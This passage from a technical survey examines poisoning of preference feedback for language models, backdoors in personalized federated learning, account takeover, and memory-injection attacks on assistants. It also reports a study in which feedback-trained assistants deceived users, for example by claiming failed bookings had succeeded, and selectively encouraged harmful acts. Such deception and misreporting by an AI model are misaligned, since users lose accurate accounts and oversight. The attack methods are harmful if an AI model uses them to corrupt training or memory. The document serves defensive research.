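A model also learns to rank answers by a false preference more easily than it learns to express that preference in its own answers. In one experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons favored answers with a negative attitude toward AI. After DPO, two models ranked the attacker's answer above the alternative for nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but the attitude appeared only somewhat more often in their answers to new prompts. Hilel and colleagues found a similar gap between multiple-choice questions and free answers. A developer would therefore overestimate the damage by testing only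 the rankings, and might miss it by reading only a few written answers.

### Choosing which labels to flip

A paid labeler usually can't add comparisons and can only mark the wrong answer on existing ones. Each wrong answer has more effect than an added false vote, because it also removes an honest one.

Each vote pulls on the score difference between A and B, with a strength of 0.5 when the model has no preference between them. In the medicine example, four votes pull toward A with a total strength of 2 and one pulls toward B with a strength of 0.5, which leaves a net pull of 1.5 toward A. Each added vote for B reduces the net pull by 0.5, so the attacker needs three to cancel it. Each flipped vote reduces it by 1, so one and a half flips would be enough, which in practice means two.

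*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves a general version for DPO in a simplified model, where fixed features of an answer determine how likely it is. Flipping a label always changes the total pull by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. Let g be the pull of the honest data on a model that already behaves as the attacker wants, and let β be the DPO setting that scales the effect of each comparison. The number of flips must then be at least

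|g| / (2β)

The size of the pool doesn't appear in this formula. If the attacker wants to change only the answer to one question, and other questions have their own features, then honest comparisons about those other questions add nothing to g and offer no extra protection, however many there are. Honest comparisons about the target question do increase g, so this is a more general form of the margin from the worked example.

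The formula gives only the minimum number of flips. The attacker may need many more, or may fail altogether, because flipping the available comparisons might not move the model in the direction the attacker wants. Determining whether any set of flips will succeed is also computationally hard in general.

An attacker may be able to match the result of an existing attack by flipping fewer comparisons. If a reward model scores answers only by length and an attacker wants longer answers, flipping one comparison whose answers differ by 30 words has the same effect as flipping three whose answers differ by 10 words each. With thousands of features, the calculation is harder, but many different sets of flips still produce an identical reward model, so an attacker can look for the smallest. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* shows how to set up this search as a standard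 optimization problem.

The experiments started from an attack that flipped 5% of the labels to make answers longer. The savings grew with the dataset:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Reduction in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,820 | None |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8–13% |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 20–30% |

The small dataset had fewer comparisons than the models had features, so it had no interchangeable flips for an attacker to exploit. A bigger pool helps the attacker in this respect because it offers more ways to reach the same result. But on HH-RLHF, even the best case only reduced the number of flips from 8,000 to about 5,600, and the attack became weaker. The smallest model's answers grew by 55% with the original flips but by 27% with the reduced set.

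The method also assumes an attacker who sees every label, knows the reward model's features and can flip any comparison in the dataset. That describes someone who has broken into the company's storage, whereas a labeler or user controls only their own labels.

### Theory that seems to require many false comparisons

One line of theory appears to contradict all this by suggesting that attacks become more expensive as the pool grows. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds invented comparisons to an honest dataset. The attacker wants to control the model's whole *policy*, which means its behavior in response to every prompt. For models that choose a single answer to each prompt, one of their results limits the number of false comparisons that the cheapest attack on a reward model needs:

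false comparisons ≤ (s|ω|² + 2n|ω|) / 0.28

Here n is the number of honest comparisons, ω is the set of reward weights that would produce the behavior the attacker wants, |ω| is the overall size of those weights, and s is the strength of a penalty on large weights. For large datasets the term containing n dominates, so doubling the honest data roughly doubles the limit. With 10,000 honest comparisons and both s and |ω| equal to 1, the limit is about 72,000.

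The formula gives an upper limit on the number of false comparisons the attacker needs. It guarantees that 72,000 are enough, but 72 could also be enough. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* therefore overstates the result when it cites this work as showing that the attacker needs a number of false comparisons proportional to the size of the original dataset.

Nika and colleagues do prove a lower limit for DPO. Leaving out a small tolerance for error, it is

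false comparisons ≥ s·D² / 0.28 − n

where D measures how far the attacker's target is from the model's starting point. With s = 1 and D = 10, the attacker needs at least about 260 false comparisons if there are 100 honest ones. With 10,000 honest ones, the limit is less than zero and so tells us nothing. The honest comparisons count in the attacker's favor here because the proof allows for the possibility that they already support the target. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that their lower limit is meaningful only if the honest dataset is small or the target is far away.

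An attacker may still need many false votes to change preferences across the whole pool. Suppose the pool's 10,000 honest votes cover 2,000 questions, each split four to one. Erasing the preference on every question takes three false votes per question, or 6,000 in total. If the pool grows to 20,000 votes on 4,000 such questions, the attacker needs 12,000. But an attacker who cares about only one question needs three votes in either case, because only the honest margin on that question matters, and would need fewer if that margin were smaller.

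The theory and the experiments differ in other ways too. Nika and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features and that training finds the exact best fit. Hilel and colleagues trained a large neural network in a single pass over their data, which may not weigh all the evidence as an exact fit would. No experiment described here tested the claim about density directly by fixing the number of false ratings about a subject and varying the number of honest ratings that contradicted them in a language model's training data. Nor did any experiment run the same attack on a pooled model and on individual ones.

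### When the voters are bots

If a company counts one vote per account on each question, an attacker needs as many fake accounts as the honest margin to erase a preference. An attacker with 24,000 accounts, roughly the number in the copying campaigns that Anthropic uncovered, could erase a preference that 40,000 honest people held by 80% to 20%. Three accounts would be enough for the rare question about medicines.

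Without a limit on ratings per account, one user could supply all 1,000 false ratings in the experiment with financial headlines. If the company accepts at most 50 ratings a day from each account, the same attack takes one account 20 days, or 20 accounts one day. Such a limit is worth having because it forces the attacker to obtain more accounts or wait, and both leave traces. It won't protect a subject that hardly anyone rates, because the attacker can stay well below the limit.

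Identity checks raise the price of each account. At $5 each, 20 accounts would cost $100, which would deter a prankster but not a company that wants its product recommended. The checks also establish only that a person exists, so they don't stop someone from paying real people to vote, or a real labeler from lying. They can also put off honest users. If half of them stop rating rather than show a passport, a split of 80 to 20 becomes 40 to 10, and the attacker needs 30 false votes to tie the vote instead of 60.

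Bots are a much simpler problem with individual models, because a bot's ratings train only its own model, which no real person uses. An attacker with 24,000 fake accounts could spoil 24,000 models without affecting a single real user, so the company's only reason to remove the accounts would be the computing they waste. To affect Ana, the attacker would need to get into her account, and more fake accounts wouldn't help with that. This is probably the clearest advantage of isolation, though it disappears if the company also uses everyone's ratings to train a shared base model.

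Some public chatbot rankings, which also combine strangers' opinions, face the same problem. They show visitors two answers from unnamed models and turn the votes into scores with a formula such as Bradley-Terry. Each vote counts toward a model's overall score rather than its score on one question, so honest votes are plentiful. But neighbors in the ranking are often nearly tied. If one model beats another by 5,050 votes to 4,950, a hundred false votes are enough to remove its lead. The attacker must also recognize which answer came from which model, an obstacle that someone rating an assistant's answers doesn't face. False votes in a ranking damage reputations, but they would change a model's behavior only if a developer trained on them.

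Shopping and film sites have long had trouble with fake profiles that give one item top marks. If an item has 20 honest ratings averaging 3 stars, 20 false five-star ratings raise its average to 4. If it has 2,000 honest ratings with the same average, they raise it only to 3.02. False feedback on an assistant's answers likewise has more effect where honest ratings are few, but the arithmetic isn't exactly the same, because a reward model also learns from ratings of similar answers.

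Honest people can also behave like bots if they let a language model do their rating. Suppose 34 of 100 labelers hand their comparisons to the same model, which always picks B. (This matches the 34% of Prolific participants who admitted using language models for written answers, but the share for comparisons could be quite different.) The other 66 judge for themselves and prefer A by 73% to 27%, which gives A about 48 votes and B about 18. With the model's 34 votes added, B wins by 52 to 48.

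None of these labelers meant to mislead, and each account belongs to a real person, so neither identity checks nor rate limits would catch them. Their mistakes don't cancel out in the pool because they all come from one source. An attacker who influenced that source would gain all 34 votes. A per-user model could have the same problem if its user delegated the ratings, but that user's choice of tool wouldn't affect anyone else.

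### Misleading feedback without an attacker

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users is the best-documented case of pooled ratings helping to make a widely used assistant worse. OpenAI later said that its standard pre-release tests had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model did not include one specifically for flattery, and the company released the update.

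More ratings would not have corrected the bias toward flattery. A large pool cancels errors that differ from person to person, but if most people are somewhat more likely to reward an answer that flatters them, more ratings only measure that tendency more precisely. Robust aggregation would not have helped either, because it discards the ratings of the few who disagree with the majority. The warning came from testers whose judgment didn't depend on how many users clicked.

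Individual models would have changed who was affected. A user who never rewarded flattery would have kept an assistant that didn't flatter, instead of getting the same update as everyone else in the pool. But one who enjoyed flattery would have trained their own assistant to flatter more, perhaps more than the average of everyone's clicks would have.

Hilel and colleagues mention the episode as evidence that learning from users can go wrong, and argue that the risk extends to specific false claims and insecure code. The episode also points to an especially easy kind of target, one that honest votes already favor. A saboteur who wanted the assistant to flatter people would have needed no false votes, because the margin among honest votes already favored flattery.

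## Whether poison passes through the shared components

In a mixed system, strangers' false ratings can affect Ana's model through the shared part, and her personal part may block that effect or let it through. No published experiment seems to have tested this with human preferences and a personalized language model. The closest evidence comes from *personalized federated learning*, where researchers have attacked and defended small models, mostly image classifiers, for several years. A private part stopped simple attacks by a single user, but attacks designed with the private part in mind usually got past it.

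### How federated learning works

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to a random group of users. Each device trains the model on its owner's data and returns only an *update*, which lists how much each weight changed. The server averages the updates, counting users with more data more heavily, and applies the average to the shared model. Developers have used the method for phone keyboards and medical images (Qin, Yao et al., *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, 2023).

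A false update spreads the same way as an honest one. If ten users with equal amounts of data take part in a round, and one of them raises a weight by 1 while the others leave it unchanged, that weight rises by 0.1 in the model everybody receives next.

The personalized form gives each user their own model. Some methods share the whole model and let each user adapt a copy. Others share most of the layers and keep a few on the user's device, where other people's updates can't change them. The second design has the same structure as a reward model with shared features and personal weights. In both settings, the attacker is an ordinary participant who wants to change other participants' models.

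The comparison has two weaknesses. Images in these experiments have a correct label, such as "ship" or "7", while many preferences have no correct answer. Many of the attackers also rewrite the training program on their own device, which someone who rates a chatbot's answers can't do. Experiments that let attackers change only their own data are therefore more relevant.

### A personal model tied to a shared one

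Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Ditto*, argued that personalization by itself makes a system harder to attack. Their method trains a shared model, w, in the usual way. It also trains a personal model, v, for each user, chosen to minimize

loss of v on the user's own data + (λ/2) × ‖v − w‖²

The last part is the squared distance between the two models, so λ sets how strongly the shared model pulls on the personal one. At λ = 0 the user learns alone. As λ grows, the personal model approaches the shared one. (Unlike the collaboration level discussed earlier, this λ has no upper limit.)

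Suppose the model is a single number, the ideal length of an answer, and the loss is half the squared distance from the user's own average. Ana's own average is 200 words and the shared value is 400. She gets 300 words with λ = 1 and 218 with λ = 0.1. If attackers raise the shared value to 1,000, she gets 600 words with λ = 1 and 273 with λ = 0.1.

The researchers tested the method on several datasets, including FEMNIST, in which each user's data is a different person's handwriting and the model must recognize 62 characters. The table gives the average accuracy for honest users.

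| Method | No attack | 20% of users have false labels | 80% have false labels | 20% send enlarged false updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 80.4% | 77.3% | 57.4% | 31.4% |
| Learning alone | 62.8% | 62.0% | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| Ditto | 83.4% | 80.2% | 67.2% | 61.3% |

Training each user's model alone was almost unaffected by the attacks, but it was much less accurate than Ditto except under the strongest attack, where it was slightly more accurate. Across all the datasets and attacks, Ditto's accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher than that of the strongest robust method for training a single model. When a fifth of users had false labels, the attack most like false ratings, even the ordinary shared model lost only 3 points, so personalization had little damage to prevent.

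The test also gave honest users help that Ana wouldn't have. Each user chose λ by trying a few values on data held back from training. Li and colleagues assumed that users could tell whether an attack was strong, and users who suspected a strong attack chose among smaller values.

They also found that when 20% of users sent enlarged false updates, training the personal model alongside the shared one gave better accuracy than adapting the finished shared model afterwards. This may be because the personal models learned from the shared one before the attack had fully corrupted it. A reward model would not have this advantage if its developer finished the shared features before fitting each new user's weights.

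These attacks are all meant to make the model worse in general, and average accuracy measures that well. It is almost useless for detecting backdoors, which Li and colleagues left to future work.

### One attacker and a private classifier

Qin and colleagues tested this in 600 experiments with six personalized methods and four backdoor attacks. The triggers included a small grid of pixels in the corner of an image (BadNet) and a faint Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole image (Blended). Only one user out of 100 or 200 was an attacker, who took part in every tenth round and could change only their own training images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the altered images made up 0.55% of the training data. An attack succeeded when an honest user's model put an image with the trigger into the class the attacker had chosen.

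Methods that share the whole model gave little or no protection. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the larger of two networks tested, the Blended attack succeeded 97.5% of the time against a single shared model and 95.6% against Ditto. Lowering Ditto's λ helped slightly but slowed learning of the real task. Another whole-model method, pFedMe, looked more resistant when users made three passes over their data in each round, but increasing this to six raised the attack's success by 15 points.

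FedRep did much better. It shares the layers that turn an image into a list of features, while each user keeps a private classifier that turns those features into a label. Most attacks on it succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the Blended attack succeeded less than 20% of the time.

The shared layers in every user's model had still learned the trigger. When Qin and colleagues plotted the features of images, those with the trigger formed their own cluster. But the poison had little effect on honest users, because they had trained their classifiers only on clean images and the classifiers had never learned to connect that cluster with the attacker's label.

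Training the whole model on clean data for longer didn't remove the backdoor. After 50 passes over each user's own images, the Blended attack succeeded as often as before. Retraining only the classifier didn't help either, unless the user first replaced its weights with random ones. The table shows how often the Blended attack succeeded against a shared model on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Before | Existing classifier retrained | Fresh classifier trained |
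|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ConvNet) | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% |
| Larger (ResNet-18) | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% |

A likely reason is that a classifier of this kind multiplies each feature by a weight, and training changes a weight only when its feature is present. A feature that responds only to the trigger is absent from all of Ana's clean images, so her training never changes the weight that connects it to the attacker's label, however long she continues. A fresh classifier starts without that connection. The remaining 47.2% on the larger network may come from triggers that also affect features present in Ana's images.

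Another method, FedBN, keeps only the normalization layers private, which rescale the signals inside a network. On the larger network, FedBN held all four attacks below 20% when users had different mixes of photographs, but it gave no protection against the Blended attack when their data were alike. Private layers trained on similar data end up similar, so a backdoor that works in the attacker's model also works in everyone else's. On this evidence, private layers work best when users differ, which is also when robust pooling works worst.

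### Attacks built to survive personalization

Later attacks do not need a new connection in the victim's classifier. *BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes an image with the trigger produce the features of the class the attacker wants. If the attacker wants a photograph of a truck classified as a bird, the shared layers learn to give the marked truck the features of a bird. Any classifier that recognizes birds will then make the mistake, including one that Ana trained entirely on her own clean photographs.

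The attacker first trains their own classifier only on clean images, so that it resembles an honest user's. They then hold the classifier fixed and adjust the shared layers until it misclassifies the marked images. They also add random noise to the classifier during training, so that the attack works on a range of classifiers instead of only their own.

With 2 attackers among 50 users, BapFL succeeded 94% of the time on handwritten digits (MNIST), 81% on pictures of clothing and 59% on CIFAR-10. On the digits, an attack that only poisoned the data, like those of Qin and colleagues, reached 14%, while BapFL with a single attacker still reached 90%. Training a fresh classifier, which had worked before, reduced BapFL's success on the digits only from 94% to 89%, because a fresh classifier also learns to recognize the genuine features that the trigger imitates.

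Ye and colleagues also varied how many layers the users shared. Sharing six of the network's eleven layers instead of seven lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one point and cut the success rate of older attacks by more than 40 points, but BapFL still succeeded 59% of the time. Sharing even fewer layers protected users better but made their models noticeably less accurate. On the digits, BapFL's success rate also fell from nearly 100% when users had similar mixes of classes to 47% when their mixes were very different.

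In *Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024), the attacker also designs the trigger. The attack, PFedBA, searches for a pattern that changes the model's weights in nearly the same direction as honest training does. So when Ana adapts the model to her clean data, her training does little to undo the backdoor. With 10 attackers among 100 users, PFedBA succeeded more than 80% of the time on all four datasets against all ten personalized methods tested, including Ditto, FedRep and FedBN.

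*Bad-PFL* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure of earlier attacks to hand-designed triggers, which tend not to survive personalization. Its attack builds the trigger from natural features of the data, and trains the trigger and the model together so that each strengthens the other. *DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of the signal for an image's average brightness with random noise, which slightly alters the whole image instead of one corner.

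The table compares results on CIFAR-10. The experiments used different networks and training settings, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Attack | Attackers | What users keep private | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 1 of 100 | Final classifier | Below 20% |
| Ordinary attack with a fixed trigger | 10 of 100 | Final classifier | 60% |
| PFedBA | 10 of 100 | Final classifier | 99% |
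| BapFL | 2 of 50 | Last five layers | 59% |
| BadNet | 10 of 100 | Normalization layers | 95% |
| Bad-PFL | 10 of 100 | Normalization layers | 92% |
| DCInject | 10 of 100 | Normalization layers | 97% |

The ordinary attacks are the most worrying because they need no clever trigger. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, a fixed trigger got past private classifiers 60% of the time on CIFAR-10, but only 29% on pictures of clothing. In tests by Birhan and colleagues, the old BadNet patch did about as well as attacks designed for personalized systems. Qin and colleagues found strong protection, but probably in part because they tested only one attacker, who took part in few rounds.

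On a service with a million users, one user in ten would mean 100,000 accounts, about four times as many as Anthropic found in the copying campaigns described earlier. It is unclear whether an attacker needs that share, because these experiments used 50 to 200 users and none tested what happens to a fixed number of attackers as the number of honest users grows into the millions.

In *BAPFL* (Zeng, Lou and colleagues, 2025), PFL stands for *prototype-based* federated learning rather than the usual personalized federated learning. The paper's name differs from that of the earlier attack only in its capitals. Users in this system share the average features of each class, called prototypes, instead of model weights. An ordinary backdoor succeeded only 10–20% of the time, compared with more than 80% in standard federated learning, because each user's final layer stayed private. Users who had no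 examples of the attacker's target class were also hard to fool, since their models had not learned to predict it. A specially designed attack again did much better, improving on ordinary ones by 35–75%.

### Defenses against the newer attacks

Robust aggregation, the obvious defense for the shared components, can fail when attackers make their updates look normal. When Lyu and colleagues combined FedRep with a trimmed mean on pictures of clothing, PFedBA still succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 93% without trimming. Multi-Krum, which averages only the updates that lie closest to one another, cut BapFL's success rate on the digits from 94% to 9%, but the rate rose to 71% when Ye and colleagues kept the attacker's update close to an honest one.

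*BDPFL* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had more success by changing the training on the user's device. Each user trains one model to exchange with the server and another that never leaves the device. The two learn from each other's predictions and inner layers. The private model copies less from the deeper layers of the exchanged one, where the researchers expect backdoors to be. The method also compares heatmaps of the image regions each model relies on, because a model with a backdoor tends to concentrate on the trigger.

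With 3 attackers among 100 users, this reduced BapFL's success on CIFAR-10 from 64% to 1% and PFedBA's from 100% to 6%, with no loss of accuracy. Against an older attack, success fell from 82% to 15% without the heatmaps and to 2% with them. These are the best results for any defense described here, but Zhu and colleagues obtained them on small image models, and their tests came before DCInject. Newer triggers can resist defenses that work well on old ones. When Birhan and colleagues applied a backdoor-removal method to a small network, the success of the BadNet patch fell from 98% to 10%, while that of one version of DCInject fell only from 97% to 89%.

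The defense would also require a company that trains reward models to keep two models per user and to have enough data from each user to train both. Users in the CIFAR-10 experiments had about 500 labeled images each on average, while Ana may have rated 20 pairs of answers.

### The shared layers of a reward model

Of the reward models described earlier, those that combine shared features with personal weights match FedRep most closely. The features correspond to FedRep's shared layers, and Ana's weights correspond to her private classifier. In the other designs, each user's predicted reward depends more on the shared components.

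| Reward design | Closest federated arrangement | What Ana's own feedback could block |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features with personal weights | Private final classifier | A feature that responds only to the trigger, if her weight on it starts near zero |
| User embedding | Whole model shared, with a private input | Probably little, because the shared layers still produce the answer |
| Latent variable | Shared network that produces each user's personal part | Probably little, because her feedback trains nothing |

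This table is an inference from how the systems work, since nobody has run these attacks on reward models. For the latent variable, though, *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?* describes a similar case, an attack on systems in which one shared network generates every user's personal model. Poisoning that network spread the backdoor to honest users' personal models and reduced the number of compromised users the attack needed. In a reward model with a latent variable, a shared encoder similarly produces the numbers that represent Ana, so an attacker might corrupt those numbers as well as the way the model uses them.

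In the design with personal weights, the starting values can determine whether a new user inherits a backdoor. Suppose the developer gives every new user the average weights of existing users and then adjusts them with the new user's comparisons. If false ratings have created a feature that responds to a trigger phrase, the average weight on it may be well above zero. Ana has never rated an answer containing the phrase, so none of her comparisons changes that weight, and she inherits the backdoor. If her weight starts at zero, it stays there. The difference is the same as between retraining an old classifier and training a new one, and choosing the right starting values would take a developer little effort.

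A fresh start wouldn't stop an attack like BapFL, which disguises the trigger as something people already want. Suppose a planted phrase makes the shared layers score an answer as more detailed than it is. Ana likes detail, so her own honest ratings have given that feature a high weight. If she lowered the weight to correct the error, she would also lose the detailed answers she wants.

Poison passes through shared features more easily when users' personal weights can't be negative. Suppose there are three shared features, and each user's weights on them add up to 1. Ana's are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and Ben's are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If the planted phrase raises all three features by 0.5, the reward rises by 0.5 for Ana, Ben and every other user. An image classifier doesn't have this weakness, because its weights can be positive or negative. In a reward model that allows negative weights, the same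 phrase would not change the reward for a user with weights of 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1.

BapFL's attackers create their disguise by controlling the training on their devices. Someone who can only submit ratings might get a similar result with many fake accounts that appear to have different tastes but always prefer answers containing the phrase. No single set of personal weights would explain all of those accounts, so training might raise several shared features at once. The accounts' varied tastes would serve the same purpose as the noise that BapFL adds to the attacker's classifier.

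Personalization may also confine some of the poison to the account that submits it. When a fake account submits odd preferences, the system can fit part of them with that account's personal weights, which leaves less to affect the shared features. The same happened with FedRep, where the attacker's own classifier learned the connection to the false label and stayed on the attacker's device. A BapFL attacker prevents this by holding the classifier fixed, but a rater can't do the same with personal weights because the company's software fits them. This is one reason to expect somewhat better protection in a feedback system than these attacks suggest.

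Poison doesn't always need a trigger to pass through the shared part. Ana's ratings can correct a fault only if it shows up in answers she rates. If strangers make the shared reward model favor flattery, she will often see flattering answers and can mark them down. If they make it favor a false claim about two uncommon medicines, her 20 comparisons probably won't cover the subject, and the personal part won't correct the error. Pooled feedback is already weakest on rare subjects, and the personal part is also least likely to help there.

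### What researchers have tested in language models

*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) proposes the system closest to a direct test. Each user trains a shared language model and a private LoRA add-on together, using DPO on their own comparisons. Users send only their changes to the shared model to a server, which averages them. In one experiment, five simulated users with 120 comparisons each trained DistilGPT-2, a very small model with about 82 million parameters. After 80 rounds, the personalized models ranked about 80% of their users' own training comparisons correctly. The comparisons with other methods measured convergence and accuracy, and they involved no attackers.

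Although each user keeps a private add-on, this design is probably closer to sharing a whole model than to FedRep. The shared language model can answer a prompt by itself, and each add-on starts out with no effect. A backdoor in the shared model could therefore link a trigger to the attacker's answer without Ana's add-on, and her clean comparisons would not train her add-on to cancel it. However, Jiang and Sarkar found that users' updates to the shared model differed much less as training went on. They argue that this was partly because the add-ons had absorbed individual tastes. If so, a fake account's add-on might also absorb some of that account's false preferences.

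Other studies test attacks on language models in federated training, but without giving each user a private part of the model. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious users trained on example refusals rather than ratings and made the shared assistant refuse to discuss a chosen topic. Refusals became more common as the share of malicious users rose from 1% to 20%.

*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) shows that standard robust aggregation can do little in such a system. In its tests, ten users trained Llama 3.1 8B, and 30% of them were malicious. On one mix of data, a rule-based safety score was 51.7 with plain averaging, 51.5 with a trimmed mean and 60.2 with Multi-Krum. On another mix, Multi-Krum lowered the score from 49.4 to 46.0. The shared part of a mixed system is trained in the same way, so a developer shouldn't assume that these rules would keep poison out of it.

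Work on federated preference learning has begun to consider attackers. *FedDetox* (2026) aims to make federated DPO more robust for small language models by cleaning the data on each user's device. *FIRM* (2025), which trains one model on several goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, acknowledges that malicious users could in theory reverse its safety mechanism to make the model less safe. It leaves personalization to future work.

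*Vision Paper* (2026) raises the familiar problem of telling an honest minority from attackers. A community that sincerely distrusts medical institutions can send the same updates as an attacker spreading medical misinformation, and the paper states, "No existing method handles this." The paper suggests comparing updates with those of a few trusted users, or testing whether a proposed update changes how answers are ranked on prompts with a known safe answer. Either check would make an attack harder but wouldn't solve the problem. The paper's own experiments concern training stability and privacy.

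An experiment on poison in a mixed reward model would not need much computing. Researchers could train shared features on a public set of comparisons in which 1% of the accounts always prefer answers containing a chosen phrase. They could then hold the features fixed, fit weights for new honest users from 20 comparisons each, and count how often the phrase makes a worse answer win. Running the same attack on a pooled reward model would show how much of the attack's effect the personal weights block. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with fake accounts that imitate a range of tastes, to test whether the weights still protect users when the attacker plans for them.

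## Attacks that remain when one person's feedback decides

If only Ana's feedback has ever shaped her model, an attacker can't influence it with fake accounts and must instead change what the model receives as her feedback. The attacker can take over her account, get her assistant to record outside text as her preference, or persuade her to reward wrong answers. Even without an attacker, Ana may want something harmful herself and reward the model for it.

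### Taking over the account

An intruder in Ana's account needs few false ratings. If 20 of the 100 comparisons in her name are false, the poisoning ratio is 20%. In a pool of a million comparisons, the same 20 are 0.002%. Say her 80 honest comparisons favor short answers by 60 to 20, which gives a score difference of 1.1. Twenty false votes for long answers cut the difference to 0.4, and another 20 erase it. That is perhaps an evening's clicking. (The pool isn't always safer, since three false votes were enough to tie the rare question about medicines.)

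Logins are fairly easy to steal. IBM (2026) reports that malware exposed more than 300,000 ChatGPT credentials in 2025. Two-factor login doesn't stop a newer kind of theft, in which malware copies the session token that keeps a browser signed in. Gizmodo's *There’s a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* describes sellers on Telegram who offer these tokens with bulk discounts and money-back guarantees. The identity company Okta analyzed one free sample from August 2026, which contained data from 5,871 infected machines.

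Account recovery is another weak point. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* recounts how people got past two-factor login by asking a support bot to change the email address on file. Willison (2026) writes that Meta had given the bot the ability to "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process." Assistant accounts with careless recovery would have the same problem. OpenAI now offers an optional mode that requires a passkey or a physical key and removes recovery by email, text message or support staff (Bansal, *OpenAI Launches Phishing-Resistant Security Mode for High-Risk ChatGPT Accounts*).

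Account thieves so far seem to want paid access, money and data, not influence over what a model learns. Responses to these thefts usually address access and money too. PYMNTS's *Hackers Target Claude Accounts With Malware That Steals Login Sessions* reports that Anthropic signed out the affected accounts, removed stored payment methods and refunded fraudulent charges. If an intruder had also submitted false ratings and a personal model had trained on them, those steps would not undo the training.

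### Outside text stored as a preference

An attacker doesn't need Ana's login if her assistant will save a sentence from a web page as one of her preferences. Companies already try this for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of links from email traffic and found 50 such attempts by 31 real businesses. A typical "Summarize with AI" button opened the reader's assistant with a ready-made request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools make these buttons easy to add. Microsoft counted attempts, and it notes that their success varied between assistants and over time.

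Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how often a more determined attack succeeds. They hid one reusable template in ordinary documents and followed each false memory through three stages:

- **Saving.** When the assistant managed its own memory, it saved false memories about the user's tastes and beliefs in 64% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8% with GPT-5.5. The other four models fell in between.
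- **Retrieval.** In a later conversation on a related subject, the system retrieved the memory 90–95% of the time. On unrelated subjects it did so 3–8% of the time.
- **Use.** Once the model had the memory in front of it, its answers on related subjects followed the memory in 42% to 85% of conversations.

Over all three stages, the attack succeeded in 41–74% of related conversations, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of unrelated ones.

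No instruction-based defense worked on all six models. One optimized set of instructions cut the saving rate on Kimi-K2.6 to 6%, but the rate rose back to 65% when the attacker adapted. Marking outside text as untrusted kept the rate below 5% on Kimi-K2.6 but left it at 79% on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Scanning documents before the assistant reads them looked promising. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports few dedicated defenses and criticizes some earlier research for assuming that the attacker could already access the memory or log in as the user.

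An assistant can also save another person's preference as its own user's. *Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found this error in five memory systems.

All of these attacks change an assistant's notes without changing its weights, so an assistant with pooled weights and a separate memory for each user is just as exposed. So although isolation doesn't stop these attacks, they aren't a reason to prefer pooled ratings. They do become preference poisoning if a developer trains Ana's model on her saved memories, or in a system like that of Nam and colleagues, where the personal part of the reward model is a text summary of the user.

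These attacks can also reach many users at once, even when each user's feedback is isolated. Suppose 100,000 people ask their assistants to summarize the same popular page, and it plants a lasting false memory in 10% of those assistants. The attacker has reached 10,000 users with one page, without shared feedback or stolen passwords.

### Winning the user's approval

Ana's ratings can also mislead her model when she gives them freely. A swindler might persuade her to give misleading ratings, and training a model to win approval can have the same result without any outsider.

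*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, over repeated rounds of conversation and training. When every user was willing to reward harmful answers, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. A therapy chatbot encouraged users who wanted to use drugs or commit theft. A booking assistant said that failed bookings had gone through, because users who couldn't see the error preferred that answer.

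In a further experiment, only 2% of the therapy users were "gameable," meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The model learned to identify these users from clues about their character and gave harmful answers only to them, behaving properly with everyone else. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Mixing safety data into the training helped little. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

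That model learned from everyone, so pooling didn't protect the 2%. Individual models probably wouldn't protect them either. A model that learns from one gameable user receives nothing but gameable feedback, and it doesn't have to learn whom to target. What might save that user is the small amount of data. Williams and colleagues generated 76,800 starting situations for the therapy conversations, and a few hundred ratings may not be enough to overcome a model's safety training. (Their users were language models following instructions, so 2% is not an estimate of how many real people are gameable.)

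Later work suggests that feedback isn't the main source of flattery, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at each stage of training in three models with published training recipes. The models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Ana's individual model would start from a model like these, so it would probably flatter her before she rated anything.

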